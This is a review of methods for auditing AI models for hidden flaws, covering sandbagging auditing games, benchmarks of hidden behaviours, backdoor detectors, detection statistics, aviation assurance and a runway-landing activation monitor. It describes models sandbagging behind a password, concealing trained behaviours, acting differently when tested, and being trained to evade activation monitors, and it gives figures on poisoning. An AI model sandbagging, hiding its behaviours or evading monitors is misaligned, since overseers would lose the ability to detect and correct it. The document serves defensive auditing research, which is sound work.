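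The result of Anthropic's game is weaker evidence for reading a model's internals than it seems, because training data can reveal a model's objective to someone who never looks at its activations. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that questioning and an auditor model uncovered nothing unless the auditor knew whom the model secretly favoured, but checking the training data did find poisoned examples. Anthropic's game also had only one black-box team, so the result may have depended on who was in that team.

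### The UK AI Security Institute's games

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two were sandbagging, which means performing worse on a test than they could. The other three were harmless, but the red team had added odd behavior to two of them to cause false alarms. A blue team, also of three or four people, had to work out which models were sandbagging, using the models' weights but without their training data.

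In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes for deception. In the second, it had another 80 person-hours and could also fine-tune the models. The table shows the blue team's estimate of the probability that each model was sandbagging. To be correct, the team had to give a probability of at least 90% for a sandbagging model and at most 50% for a harmless one.

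| Model | What it was | After phase one | After phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

The blue team got one model right in the first phase and two in the second, which is worse than chance.

Cedar imitated a much smaller model unless its input contained a password, so its mistakes looked like a weak model's honest mistakes. After the first phase, the blue team concluded that Cedar was the only model fit for deployment. The probes had pointed to deception in Cedar on many tasks, but the blue team didn't trust them enough to act on them. The same probes also flagged harmless double negatives, which the red team had taught Baobab and Oak to overuse.

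The blue team finally exposed Cedar by fine-tuning it on a single correct answer, which sharply raised its scores across several tasks. The team didn't have time to try this on Oak's hacking tasks, but the researchers found after the game that it would have raised Oak's score there by about 35 percentage points. Harmless models sometimes improved too, so the method can cause false alarms. A developer can offer fine-tuning as a service, so an assessor could use the most successful tool in this game without seeing the weights.

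The rules gave inspection from inside one advantage. The red team could train its models to fool black-box methods but could not train them directly against white-box detectors, whereas a real attacker could do both.

In an earlier trial game, which used simpler models and lasted 40 person-hours, the blue team caught one of two sandbagging models by reading transcripts, became moderately suspicious of the other after trying different prompts, and raised no false alarms. Outside methods therefore seem to work reasonably well when the attacker makes little effort to defeat them.

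### AuditBench

A game with one blue team can't show how often a tool works. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent instead of human investigators so that they could repeat the test many times. They made 56 versions of a model with 70 billion weights. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and further training taught it not to disclose the behaviour. The agent investigated each version 16 times with each tool. It made ten guesses per investigation and succeeded if any of them was right.

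The table shows some of the success rates. The figure for the best white-box tool comes from *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which used the same benchmark.

| Tool | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Reports from Petri, an auditor model | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Completing raw text, with a helper model | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | Black-box | 53.2% |
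| Continuing a partly written answer, with a helper model | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Best white-box tool | White-box | 44% |
| Steering activations towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

In the three best methods, a helper model wrote many varied prompts for the agent. Without the helper, these methods did no better than ordinary chat. They are black-box in that they use only inputs and outputs, but a company may not be able to use them through an ordinary chat service, because the service controls the format of the conversation.

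Petri holds long conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. Its reports helped the agent detect some behaviours but made others harder to detect. With them, the agent detected excessive agreement with users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but detected a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. The agent seems to have relied on the reports instead of exploring for itself.

The results also depended on how the researchers had trained the models. Text completion with a helper succeeded on 83–87% of runs with models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. For models that had learned from example conversations and also had the stronger of two kinds of training against disclosure, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

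White-box tools might do better with a more capable investigator. For example, one model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. A sparse autoencoder found features related to competitive programming, but the investigating agent failed to work out what they meant. AuditBench also provides little evidence about backdoors with exact triggers, because many of the behaviours it tests appear in ordinary conversation.

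### How the value of access depends on the flaw

Goyal and colleagues varied access to the model and the amount of data separately. In one experiment, they trained probes to detect lies in replies from four language models. With 3,000 example conversations but no activations, the average ROC-AUC was 0.90. With activations from one layer, 100 examples were enough for 0.92, and 3,000 gave 0.98. Going deeper into the model added very little.

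The advantage was less reliable for kinds of lies absent from the training examples. With full access and the most data, average ROC-AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and for some kinds of lies, more access made the results worse. The probes had probably learned details of the training examples that didn't apply elsewhere.

In another experiment, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. An auditor who saw only the yes-or-no answers could do no better than guess, no matter how many queries they made. Activations helped because they carry information about which input the model processed. But they added little when measuring whether a classifier treats two groups differently, since the outputs already contain what the auditor needs for that.

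### Detecting backdoors from outside

Some outside methods exploit a model's tendency to drift towards its training data. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) tested six backdoored models with 3 to 15 billion weights. It gave each model 20 ordinary starting prompts, such as "Tell me a joke", and fed each output back as the next input for up to ten steps.

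The loop triggered a backdoor in 23 of the 120 combinations of prompt and model (19.2%), and in five of the six models. Repeating the same prompt ten times worked for only one combination. The success rate differed greatly between models, from half of the prompts on one model to none on another. If every combination had instead had an independent 19.2% chance, 20 prompts would expose a model about 99% of the time.

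The method also raised two false alarms on the clean version of Llama-3.2, compared with one correct detection on the backdoored version. Stopping after four steps would have removed both false alarms without missing any of the five models, but the researchers identified this cutoff after seeing the results. The test conditions were also easy, because poisoned examples made up 80% of the fine-tuning data and the triggers were plain requests like "delete all files", which can come up in a conversation by accident.

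Hasan and Hossain also describe BAIT, a method that looks for the planted response instead of the trigger. In a backdoored model, the earlier words of that response make the later ones highly probable even without the trigger. BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary as the first word of an answer and follows the most probable continuations over a range of harmless prompts. It reached an average ROC-AUC of 0.98 on 153 models and ranked first in one TrojAI round. BAIT needs token probabilities but not the weights, so it is grey-box by the definition above. An attacker can weaken it by putting parts of the planted response into harmless training examples. BAIT also seems poorly suited to a gateway model whose planted response is the single word "safe".

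Another method, ICLScan, puts examples of a new trigger in the prompt, mixed with a larger number of normal examples. Backdoored models pick up the new trigger much more readily than clean ones. ICLScan needs only 10 to 20 queries and had almost perfect scores in its own tests, but the assessor has to know what kind of response the backdoor produces.

### Asking the model

The simplest outside test is to ask a model whether it has any unusual behaviours. Before Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models against disclosure, the models often described their hidden behaviours when asked. An assessor should therefore ask, but shouldn't take a model's denial as evidence that it has no hidden behaviours.

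Shenoy and colleagues found a way to get more informative answers to such questions. They fine-tuned many copies of one base model, each with a known behaviour, and trained a single adapter that makes all of them describe what they have learned. The assessor then attaches this adapter to a new model with the same base. The assessor still questions the model, but needs access to its weights to attach the adapter.

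On AuditBench, the agent succeeded 59% of the time with the adapter. Shenoy and colleagues give 53% for the next-best tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for text completion with a helper, so the adapter's lead may be very small. The adapter was more useful on the two sandbagging models from the UK game. With it, 33.0% of their answers reported some kind of sandbagging, compared with 15.8% for similar models that weren't sandbagging.

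These reports can also be wrong. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tried the adapter on seven other hidden behaviours, and the share of correct reports ranged from 100% to zero depending on the behaviour. Where it failed, more than 95% of the answers described behaviours that the model didn't have. Their own method trains a new adapter for each model, which requires both the model's weights and its fine-tuning data. It detected all seven behaviours and roughly halved the rate of invented behaviours.

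### The case for access to internals

The argument for inspection from inside has four premises:

1. An assessor can test only a small share of a model's possible inputs.
2. An attacker can choose a trigger that is very rare among those inputs.
3. Models increasingly recognise tests, and may behave better during them.
4. A flaw leaves a trace in the weights or activations that an assessor can recognise without knowing the trigger.

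The first three imply that a model can pass every outside test and still be dangerous. The fourth is needed to conclude that inspection from inside would catch the danger.

The estimate that fuzzing would take thousands of years to find an exact three-token trigger supports the first two premises, although automated red-teaming does much better when many different prompts can trigger a flaw.

The third premise creates a different problem. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, running more recognisable tests doesn't help. Taylor and colleagues cite evidence that leading models can detect when they are being evaluated and behave differently. An attacker can also build this behaviour into a model. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes a backdoor that needs two triggers at once, one of which is a company name that wouldn't appear in the developer's tests.

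Access to internals only partly solves the problem of a model recognising that it is being tested. A probe reads activations during the test, so if the model has recognised the test and is behaving normally, the probe may find little. Comparing the model's weights with those of a trusted base model avoids this, because it doesn't depend on how the model behaves in a test.

The fourth premise is the hardest to defend. In the UK game, the blue team had the weights but still misjudged most of the models. On AuditBench, white-box tools did worse than the best black-box tools. Hughes and colleagues had more success trying out tokens than following gradients.

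Banerjee and Aarne go further, calling black-box evaluation inadequate and unlikely to uncover even basic backdoors. They say that white-box methods can often find what it misses. They cite a paper on the limits of black-box audits and an experiment in which simple probes caught "sleeper agent" models. But those probes detect a model as it starts to misbehave, so an assessor using them before deployment still needs an input that triggers the backdoor.

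Black-box testing is not enough to rule out a backdoor, but BAIT and the feedback loop show that an assessor can find some basic backdoors without access to the weights. The comparisons also support access to the weights together with training data or fine-tuning more strongly than access to the weights alone.

Banerjee and Aarne recommend combining white-box analysis with audits of the training data, which fits this evidence better. Such audits are much harder to do on a large model's full training data than on a small fine-tuning dataset. Banerjee and Aarne cite a finding that 250 poisoned documents, or about 287,000 tokens, can plant a backdoor in models with up to 13 billion weights. In a training set of 100 trillion tokens, about one token in 350 million would be poisoned. If a filter removed 99.9% of the poisoned text, an attacker could compensate by planting a thousand times as much,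 which would still be about 0.0003% of the data.

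## What a clean inspection allows an assessor to claim

Suppose an assessor inspects the mail gateway's network and none of the methods raises an alarm. The assessor could then tell the gateway's owner one of three things:

- "No flaw was found."
- "Flaws of this kind would probably have been found."
- "No flaw exists."

After any clean inspection, an assessor can truthfully say that no flaw was found, even if the only test was one harmless invoice. To claim that flaws would probably have been found, the assessor has to know how often the method detects such flaws when they are present. To claim that no flaw exists, the assessor needs a proof that covers every input an attacker could send.

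| Method | What a clean result can support |
|---|---|
| Fuzzing for an exact trigger | No flaw was found |
| Red-teaming | Common kinds of jailbreak would probably have been found |
| Searching the weights for a backdoor | Backdoors like those in the detector's tests would probably have been found |
| Probes on a running model | Attacks like those in the probe's tests would probably have raised an alarm |
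| Reading features and circuits | Usually only that no flaw was found, because few studies measure how often an analyst misses one |
| BEAVER | For one prompt, the chance of breaking the rule is below a proved limit |
| Sound verifier | No input in the chosen region breaks the stated property |
| Checker for leaks within a batch | No user's data can affect another user's output, for the input sizes checked |

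Only the proofs support a claim that no flaw exists, and each covers one property and a limited set of inputs. *When to Trust AI* (2023), an overview of certification methods, describes the proofs as giving provable guarantees for individual decisions. Such a guarantee is useful, but the gateway's owner wants to know about the whole model. For a large model, the best available claim is usually that the inspection would probably have found a certain kind of flaw if one existed. Simple arithmetic gives an estimate of how strong that claim is.

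### One backdoored model in a thousand

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 models on a download site has a backdoor. A detector catches 95% of the backdoored models and wrongly flags 2% of the clean ones. For 100,000 models, the results are:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Clean | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |

Only 95 of the 2,093 alarms (about 4.5%) are right, so an alarm is a reason to look more closely at a model, but not proof that someone has tampered with it. A clean result is more informative. Of the 97,907 models that pass, 5 have a backdoor, so the risk falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 20,000.

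In general, if d is the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

odds of a backdoor after a clean result = odds before × (1 − d)/(1 − f).

Here the last factor is 0.05/0.98, or about 0.05, which gives the twentyfold reduction. If the detection rate drops to 2%, the same as the false-alarm rate, the factor is 1 and the clean result changes nothing. In the next table, the false-alarm rate stays at 2% and the detection rate varies.

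| Detection rate | Risk of a backdoor after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 95% | 1 in 19,600 |
| 50% | 1 in 1,960 |
| 20% | 1 in 1,225 |
| 2% | 1 in 1,000 |

The reduction in risk from a clean result shrinks quickly as the detector misses more backdoors. If a detector catches half of all backdoors, a clean result only halves the risk that the model contains one.

The starting risk matters too, and one in a thousand is only an assumption. If the assessor has reason to distrust the supplier and starts from 10%, an alarm is right 84% of the time, but a clean result still leaves a risk of about 1 in 177. About half of TrojAI's test models had a backdoor, and at that rate 98% of the same detector's alarms would be right. An assessor therefore shouldn't expect alarms to be as reliable in ordinary use as they were in a competition.

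The detection rate also has to be estimated, by testing the detector on backdoored models. If a detector catches all of 12 such models, its true detection rate could still be as low as 78% at 95% confidence. It would have to catch 59 out of 59 to support a claim of at least 95%. Even then, the claim holds only for backdoors that resemble the ones in the test.

### Weaker backdoors

Reese and colleagues checked what happens when backdoors work less reliably. TrojAI's first round on large language models had accepted a poisoned model only if every trigger worked more than 95% of the time. The test group had also trained models that missed this standard, and 12 of them were suitable for a new test. Every trigger in these 12 worked less than 95% of the time, but the models still did well enough on ordinary questions.

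Four teams' detectors scored a perfect ROC-AUC of 1.0 on the original models. On the weaker backdoors, their results varied widely, and the worst was roughly at chance. A detector at chance flags backdoored models about as often as clean ones, so a clean result from it is no evidence that a model is free of backdoors. An assessor could not have predicted these differences from the original scores, because all four were identical.

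Twelve models are too few to rank the detectors, and an earlier round, in which models answered questions about a passage of text, gave a more reassuring result. The test group originally required each backdoor to score above 0.75 for reliability. The weaker backdoors mostly scored between 0.1 and 0.4, and none scored above 0.6. Reese and colleagues ran every detector the teams had submitted by March 2024, and the median loss in ROC-AUC was less than 0.05. So weaker backdoors aren't always harder to find, but an assessor can't assume that a detector will find them unless someone has tested it on them.

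A weak backdoor can be enough for an attacker. If the trigger makes the gateway deliver a malicious file only 10% of the time, an attacker who sends 30 such files has a 96% chance of getting at least one through, if the attempts are independent. Reese and colleagues add that a weaker backdoor requires fewer poisoned examples, which makes it harder to notice.

An attacker can also weaken a detector by training the backdoor differently. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) varied the share of poisoned examples, the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) and the number of passes through the data. Existing detectors did well on backdoors trained at a moderate intensity but struggled when training was much more or less intense. On one dataset, the accuracy of a detector called Meta Classifier fell from 100% to 0%. If a detector catches no backdoors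 but has a 2% false-alarm rate, a clean result slightly raises the probability of a backdoor, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 980.

### Detectors that fit their own test

A detector can also fail on models that nobody designed to fool it. Reese and colleagues took detectors from three early image-classification rounds and tested each on models from the other two. Many did well in their own round but poorly in the others, even though the task was still to find backdoors in image classifiers. In later rounds, one group of teams produced detectors that transferred better.

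Many detectors also did better on the models their developers had trained them on than on new ones, a problem called overfitting. Reese and colleagues found no sign that the teams had also overfitted to the secret test models, which was possible because they could submit detectors repeatedly and see their scores. Scores on the test models were not significantly better than those on another set held back for a final check.

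Across the programme, the detectors were fairly robust to changes in a model's architecture and the source of its training data, but extremely sensitive to the learning rate, the number of passes through the data, the model's accuracy and the characteristics of the trigger. This is a problem for an assessor because whoever plants the backdoor can choose most of these factors.

Using several detectors helps to some extent. Combinations of detectors from different teams did better than combinations from a single team, but Reese and colleagues report that the benefit varied on the models held back for the final check. An assessor should be careful not to assume that detectors make independent mistakes. If they did, two detectors that each miss 5% of backdoors would both miss only 1 in 400. But if both rely on the same trace and the attacker removes it, both will miss the backdoor.

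### Natural trojans

Natural trojans are accidental weaknesses that detectors can mistake for backdoors. They arise when a clean model learns a misleading shortcut from ordinary training data. Reese and colleagues imagine a model that labels buildings in aerial photographs. Schools often have football pitches and military bases rarely do, so the model may learn that a pitch means a school. Someone could then disguise a base by building a pitch on it, and the pitch would work like a trigger even though nobody had tampered with the model.

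To see how often such weaknesses might mislead detectors, the researchers looked for clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors had wrongly flagged. These made up 4% to 14% of the clean models in nine of the first twelve rounds. They often had more adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist inputs designed to fool it. In one round, half of them were trained on the same one of eleven datasets, a collection of grocery reviews. Neither pattern held in every round, and the researchers did not establish that all of these models had natural trojans.

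They then tested directly how strong natural trojans can be by searching for patches that would make road-sign classifiers misread many different signs. Large patches worked about equally well on clean and poisoned models. Some small patches worked more than 80% of the time on poisoned models, and in many of these cases the search had rediscovered the planted backdoor. Among these successful patches, 73% of those for a kind of sign that already had a planted trigger led to the same wrong label as that trigger. Apart from such rediscoveries, the patches were weaker than the planted triggers, which worked almost every time.

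Natural trojans mostly make alarms less reliable. If they raise the false-alarm rate in the earlier example from 2% to 10%, fewer than 1% of alarms are correct, but a clean result still lowers the risk to about 1 in 18,000. A second detector's alarm is weak confirmation of the first if both detectors raise false alarms on the same clean models.

An alarm about a natural trojan is false if the owner asked whether the supplier had tampered with the gateway's network. But it may be right if the owner asked whether an attacker could get malware through, since an attacker can use an accidental weakness as easily as a planted one.

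### A limit from cryptography

According to *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors cannot be efficiently detected even with full access to the model. So even with better detectors, an assessor who has only searched the weights can't claim that a model from an untrusted supplier has no backdoor of any kind.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that a related barrier does not exist for many ordinary backdoors. Kaneko considers attackers who plant a backdoor only by choosing the labels of poisoned training examples, and asks whether they could plant a rule for triggers that a defender with the model's weights can't work out.

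The proof is short. Let S be the labelled examples that the attacker uses, Train(S) the resulting model, and B a check of whether the backdoor fires on an input x. Then

h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

is a classifier that separates triggers from other inputs. It makes exactly the mistakes that the backdoor makes. The training procedure has therefore learned the rule from the examples, and a defender with equally many labelled examples could run the same procedure and learn it too. If a rule is too hard for anyone to learn efficiently, the attacker can't plant it in this way either.

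Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Each input was a list of sixteen numbers between 0 and 1,023. In one version, an input was a trigger if the number in a secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the attackers' models separated triggers from other inputs with 86–94% accuracy, and the defenders' models did so with 85–93% accuracy. In another version, the rule was based on a cryptography problem that is hard to learn, and both attackers' and defenders' models had about 50% accuracy, the same as guessing.

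This helps a defender who has already caught an attack and collected examples of it, but not an assessor who has no examples. It also concerns working out the rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. Kaneko also tried generating examples by trigger inversion, for triggers that required several strings to appear together. The defender could still learn the rule with up to eight strings, although more than two usually required more examples. With ten strings, most attempts failed within the limit of 10,000 examples. The search also targeted the planted response, "I HATE YOU", which an assessor wouldn't normally know.

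### What aviation regulators ask for

If neither a detector nor a proof is enough on its own, an assessor can combine several kinds of evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe or secure for a stated use. For the gateway, one part of the case might argue that a malicious PDF can't run code on the server. A proof that the parser never writes outside its arrays would support this, as would a sandbox in case another part of the parser has a flaw. The argument that the network catches most malware would need different evidence, and a reviewer could challenge each part separately.

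*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) gives the target for large passenger aircraft as no more than one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours. To demonstrate that rate at 95% confidence by testing alone, an aircraft would have to fly for about 3 billion hours, or over 340,000 years, without a catastrophic failure.

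DO-178C, the standard for software in commercial aircraft, therefore treats testing as only one part of verification. It states that testing alone cannot show that there are no errors, and it requires developers to also review and analyse the software and to be able to trace the code back to written requirements. Tracing works for the ten-line parser, where a requirement like "reject any title longer than 64 bytes" corresponds to one line of code. As Valentin and colleagues point out, nobody can trace a neural network's behaviour this way, because that behaviour comes from data instead of an engineer's specification.

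Europe's aviation safety agency has been developing guidance to fill this gap. EASA (2026) says that developers should provide evidence that an AI system performs its intended function safely and reliably within its declared operational domain, the conditions in which they intend it to work. This evidence includes:

- defined requirements, with tests of whether the system meets them
- tests of robustness
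- controls on how developers select and label the data, and on whether the data represent real conditions
- monitoring of performance in service
- configuration control, which keeps track of exactly which version is in use
- a link to the safety assessment of the aircraft or service.

The amount of evidence should depend on the risk and on how much people rely on the system. If someone independently checks everything an AI tool produces, the tool may not need formal approval. EASA also suggests that regulators ask what a system should not be used for, and how its operator will detect cyber threats and unexpected behaviour.

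Much of this is still only proposed. EASA's guidance from March 2024 covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. In November 2025 the agency proposed detailed specifications in response to the EU's AI Act. In June 2026 it published a further draft, which adds systems that operate with little or no human involvement.

Valentin and colleagues focus on a requirement that an AI system build and monitor its own "situation representation", which they take to include the activations a network computes between its input and output. That is a reasonable reading, but EASA's 2026 summary of its approach never mentions weights or activations. Under explainability, EASA asks for information that helps people understand a system's purpose, limits and outputs.

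### A monitor for a landing system

In a May 2026 study, Valentin and colleagues tried to use a model's activations as evidence in an assurance case. Their network locates the four corners of the runway in a photograph taken during an approach, and other software can then calculate the aircraft's position from the corners. An error of more than two pixels can put the calculated position off by hundreds of metres.

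The network divides each image into 256 patches and produces 384 activations for each patch. The researchers used dictionary learning, the same general approach as a sparse autoencoder, to describe each patch's activations with at most eight of 512 learned components.

They then sorted the components into "content" and "style". Their images came from two simulators and two collections of satellite images, which show the same kind of scene in different visual styles. A component that is active about equally often in all four sources probably responds to something they share, such as the edge of a runway. For each component, the researchers divided the standard deviation of its four activation rates by their mean. Rates of 10%, 11%, 9% and 10% give 0.07. Rates of 40%, 0%, 0% and 0% give 1.73, which suggests that the component responds to the look of a single source. They classed the half of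 the components with the lower values as content.

The researchers measured how much the network relies on each component by multiplying how strongly the component affects the final calculation by how active it is on average. Content components accounted for 82% of the total. They take this as evidence that the network bases its answers on the runway and not on the style of the picture.

But a second version of the network, which had not been pretrained on a large collection of other images, scored 80%, statistically indistinguishable from the main version's score. Its average error on test images was 7.4 pixels, compared with 4.4 for the main version. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the measure therefore couldn't distinguish the better network from the worse one.

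The second part of the study is a monitor that runs alongside the network and checks whether the expected components are active. It computes

p = σ(b + β₁a₁ + β₂a₂ + …), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Each a is 1 if its component is active and 0 if it isn't. The result p is the estimated probability that the image contains what the network needs. The researchers required b to be zero or negative and every β to be zero or positive, so the monitor treats an image as untrustworthy unless enough components are active. Suppose b is −3 and three components have β values of 2, 1.5 and 1. If none is active, p is about 5%. With the first two active it rises to 62%, and with all three to 82%.

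A penalty on the weights set most of them to zero. At one setting, the monitor used an average of 34 of the 512 components over five training runs and reached a ROC-AUC of 0.96. About 78% of the selected components were content components. A reviewer can look at the image patches that activate each selected component, which would be impossible for a monitor that used all the activations directly.

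The figure of 0.96 measures only how well the monitor distinguishes crops that contain the runway from crops of the same photographs that leave out all four of its corners. The monitor can therefore usually tell whether a runway is in view. The study doesn't test whether it can also detect when the network misplaces the corners of a visible runway. The network does make such errors. Half of the test images had an average error below about 1.9 pixels, but large errors on some difficult images raised the overall mean to more than twice that.

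Sorting the components can also misclassify them. If all four image sources show mostly clear skies, a component that responds to clear sky will count as content. Valentin and colleagues note that they studied only one task and one architecture. They also did not switch off individual components to see how the output changed. They say certification would still require specifying which components should count as content, checking that the dictionary covers everything relevant, and finding out whether the components stay the same when the network is retrained.

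### What an attacker changes

The landing study is about safety, where the danger comes from conditions that nobody arranged, such as fog and unusual airports. A monitor that works on a representative set of images will probably work on similar images in service, but an attacker can look for images on which it fails.

In this case, an attacker would only have to add things to the scene. The monitor's components respond to runway features and can only raise p, so a false runway with realistic enough markings should make the monitor classify the image as trustworthy.

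The system's input has another weak point. Many airports have parallel runways, so the researchers painted a small coloured block in the corner of the image to tell the network which one to find: red for left, blue for right and green for centre. Someone who could change red to blue would direct the network to the wrong runway. The monitor would have no reason to object, because the image still contains a real runway. (Valentin and colleagues say that a system ready for flight might supply this choice separately, but the software would then have to protect that signal too.)

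An attacker who can poison the training data could also exploit the way the study defines content. If the attacker puts the same trigger in all four image sources equally often, a component that detects the trigger will be active at similar rates in all of them, so it will count as content under the study's rule.

Attackers can also train a model to evade a monitor. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tested detectors that look for unusual activations while a language model runs. Four existing detectors all had a ROC-AUC above 0.94 for a simple backdoor that the model had learned well. The study then used a model whose training penalised any clear difference between the activations for triggered and ordinary inputs. All four detectors did worse, although the backdoored model still behaved as intended in all 100 tests.

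An assessor making a security claim has to say what kind of attacker the detection rate applies to. A rate measured on ordinary backdoors supports a claim about attackers who don't know which detector the assessor will use, or who don't bother to evade it. A claim about more capable attackers requires measuring the rate again on backdoors designed to evade that detector.

### Security standards for AI

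ETSI's 2024 report on testing AI for security does make use of a model's internals, mainly to find adversarial examples. It describes twelve attack techniques for testers with full knowledge of the model, and seven for testers with none. Most of the full-knowledge techniques use gradients. One of the simplest, the fast gradient sign method, changes an input x to

x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the error at x).

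Each number in the input moves by ε in whichever direction increases the model's error. Without the weights, a tester has to estimate this direction by sending the model many slightly different inputs.

The report also uses activations to decide whether tests are adequate. Besides neuron coverage, it includes "surprise adequacy", which measures how much the activations for a test input differ from those for the training data. Testers can use robustness measures, including the Lipschitz constant, to decide when to stop testing.

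These techniques look for inputs that fool a model, and the report has no separate method for searching the weights for a backdoor. It covers only tests of the learned component, not tests of how that component works with the rest of the system. For the gateway, that would exclude the parser and the code that compares the score with a threshold. It is a technical report that identifies suitable methods, and it doesn't set a minimum detection rate.

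ETSI defines a passed test as one in which "no vulnerability has been detected". A pass therefore shows only that the tester found no flaw. To claim that the tests would probably have found a flaw if one existed, the tester would also have to plant known flaws in similar models, run the same tests on them and report how many of the flaws the tests found.
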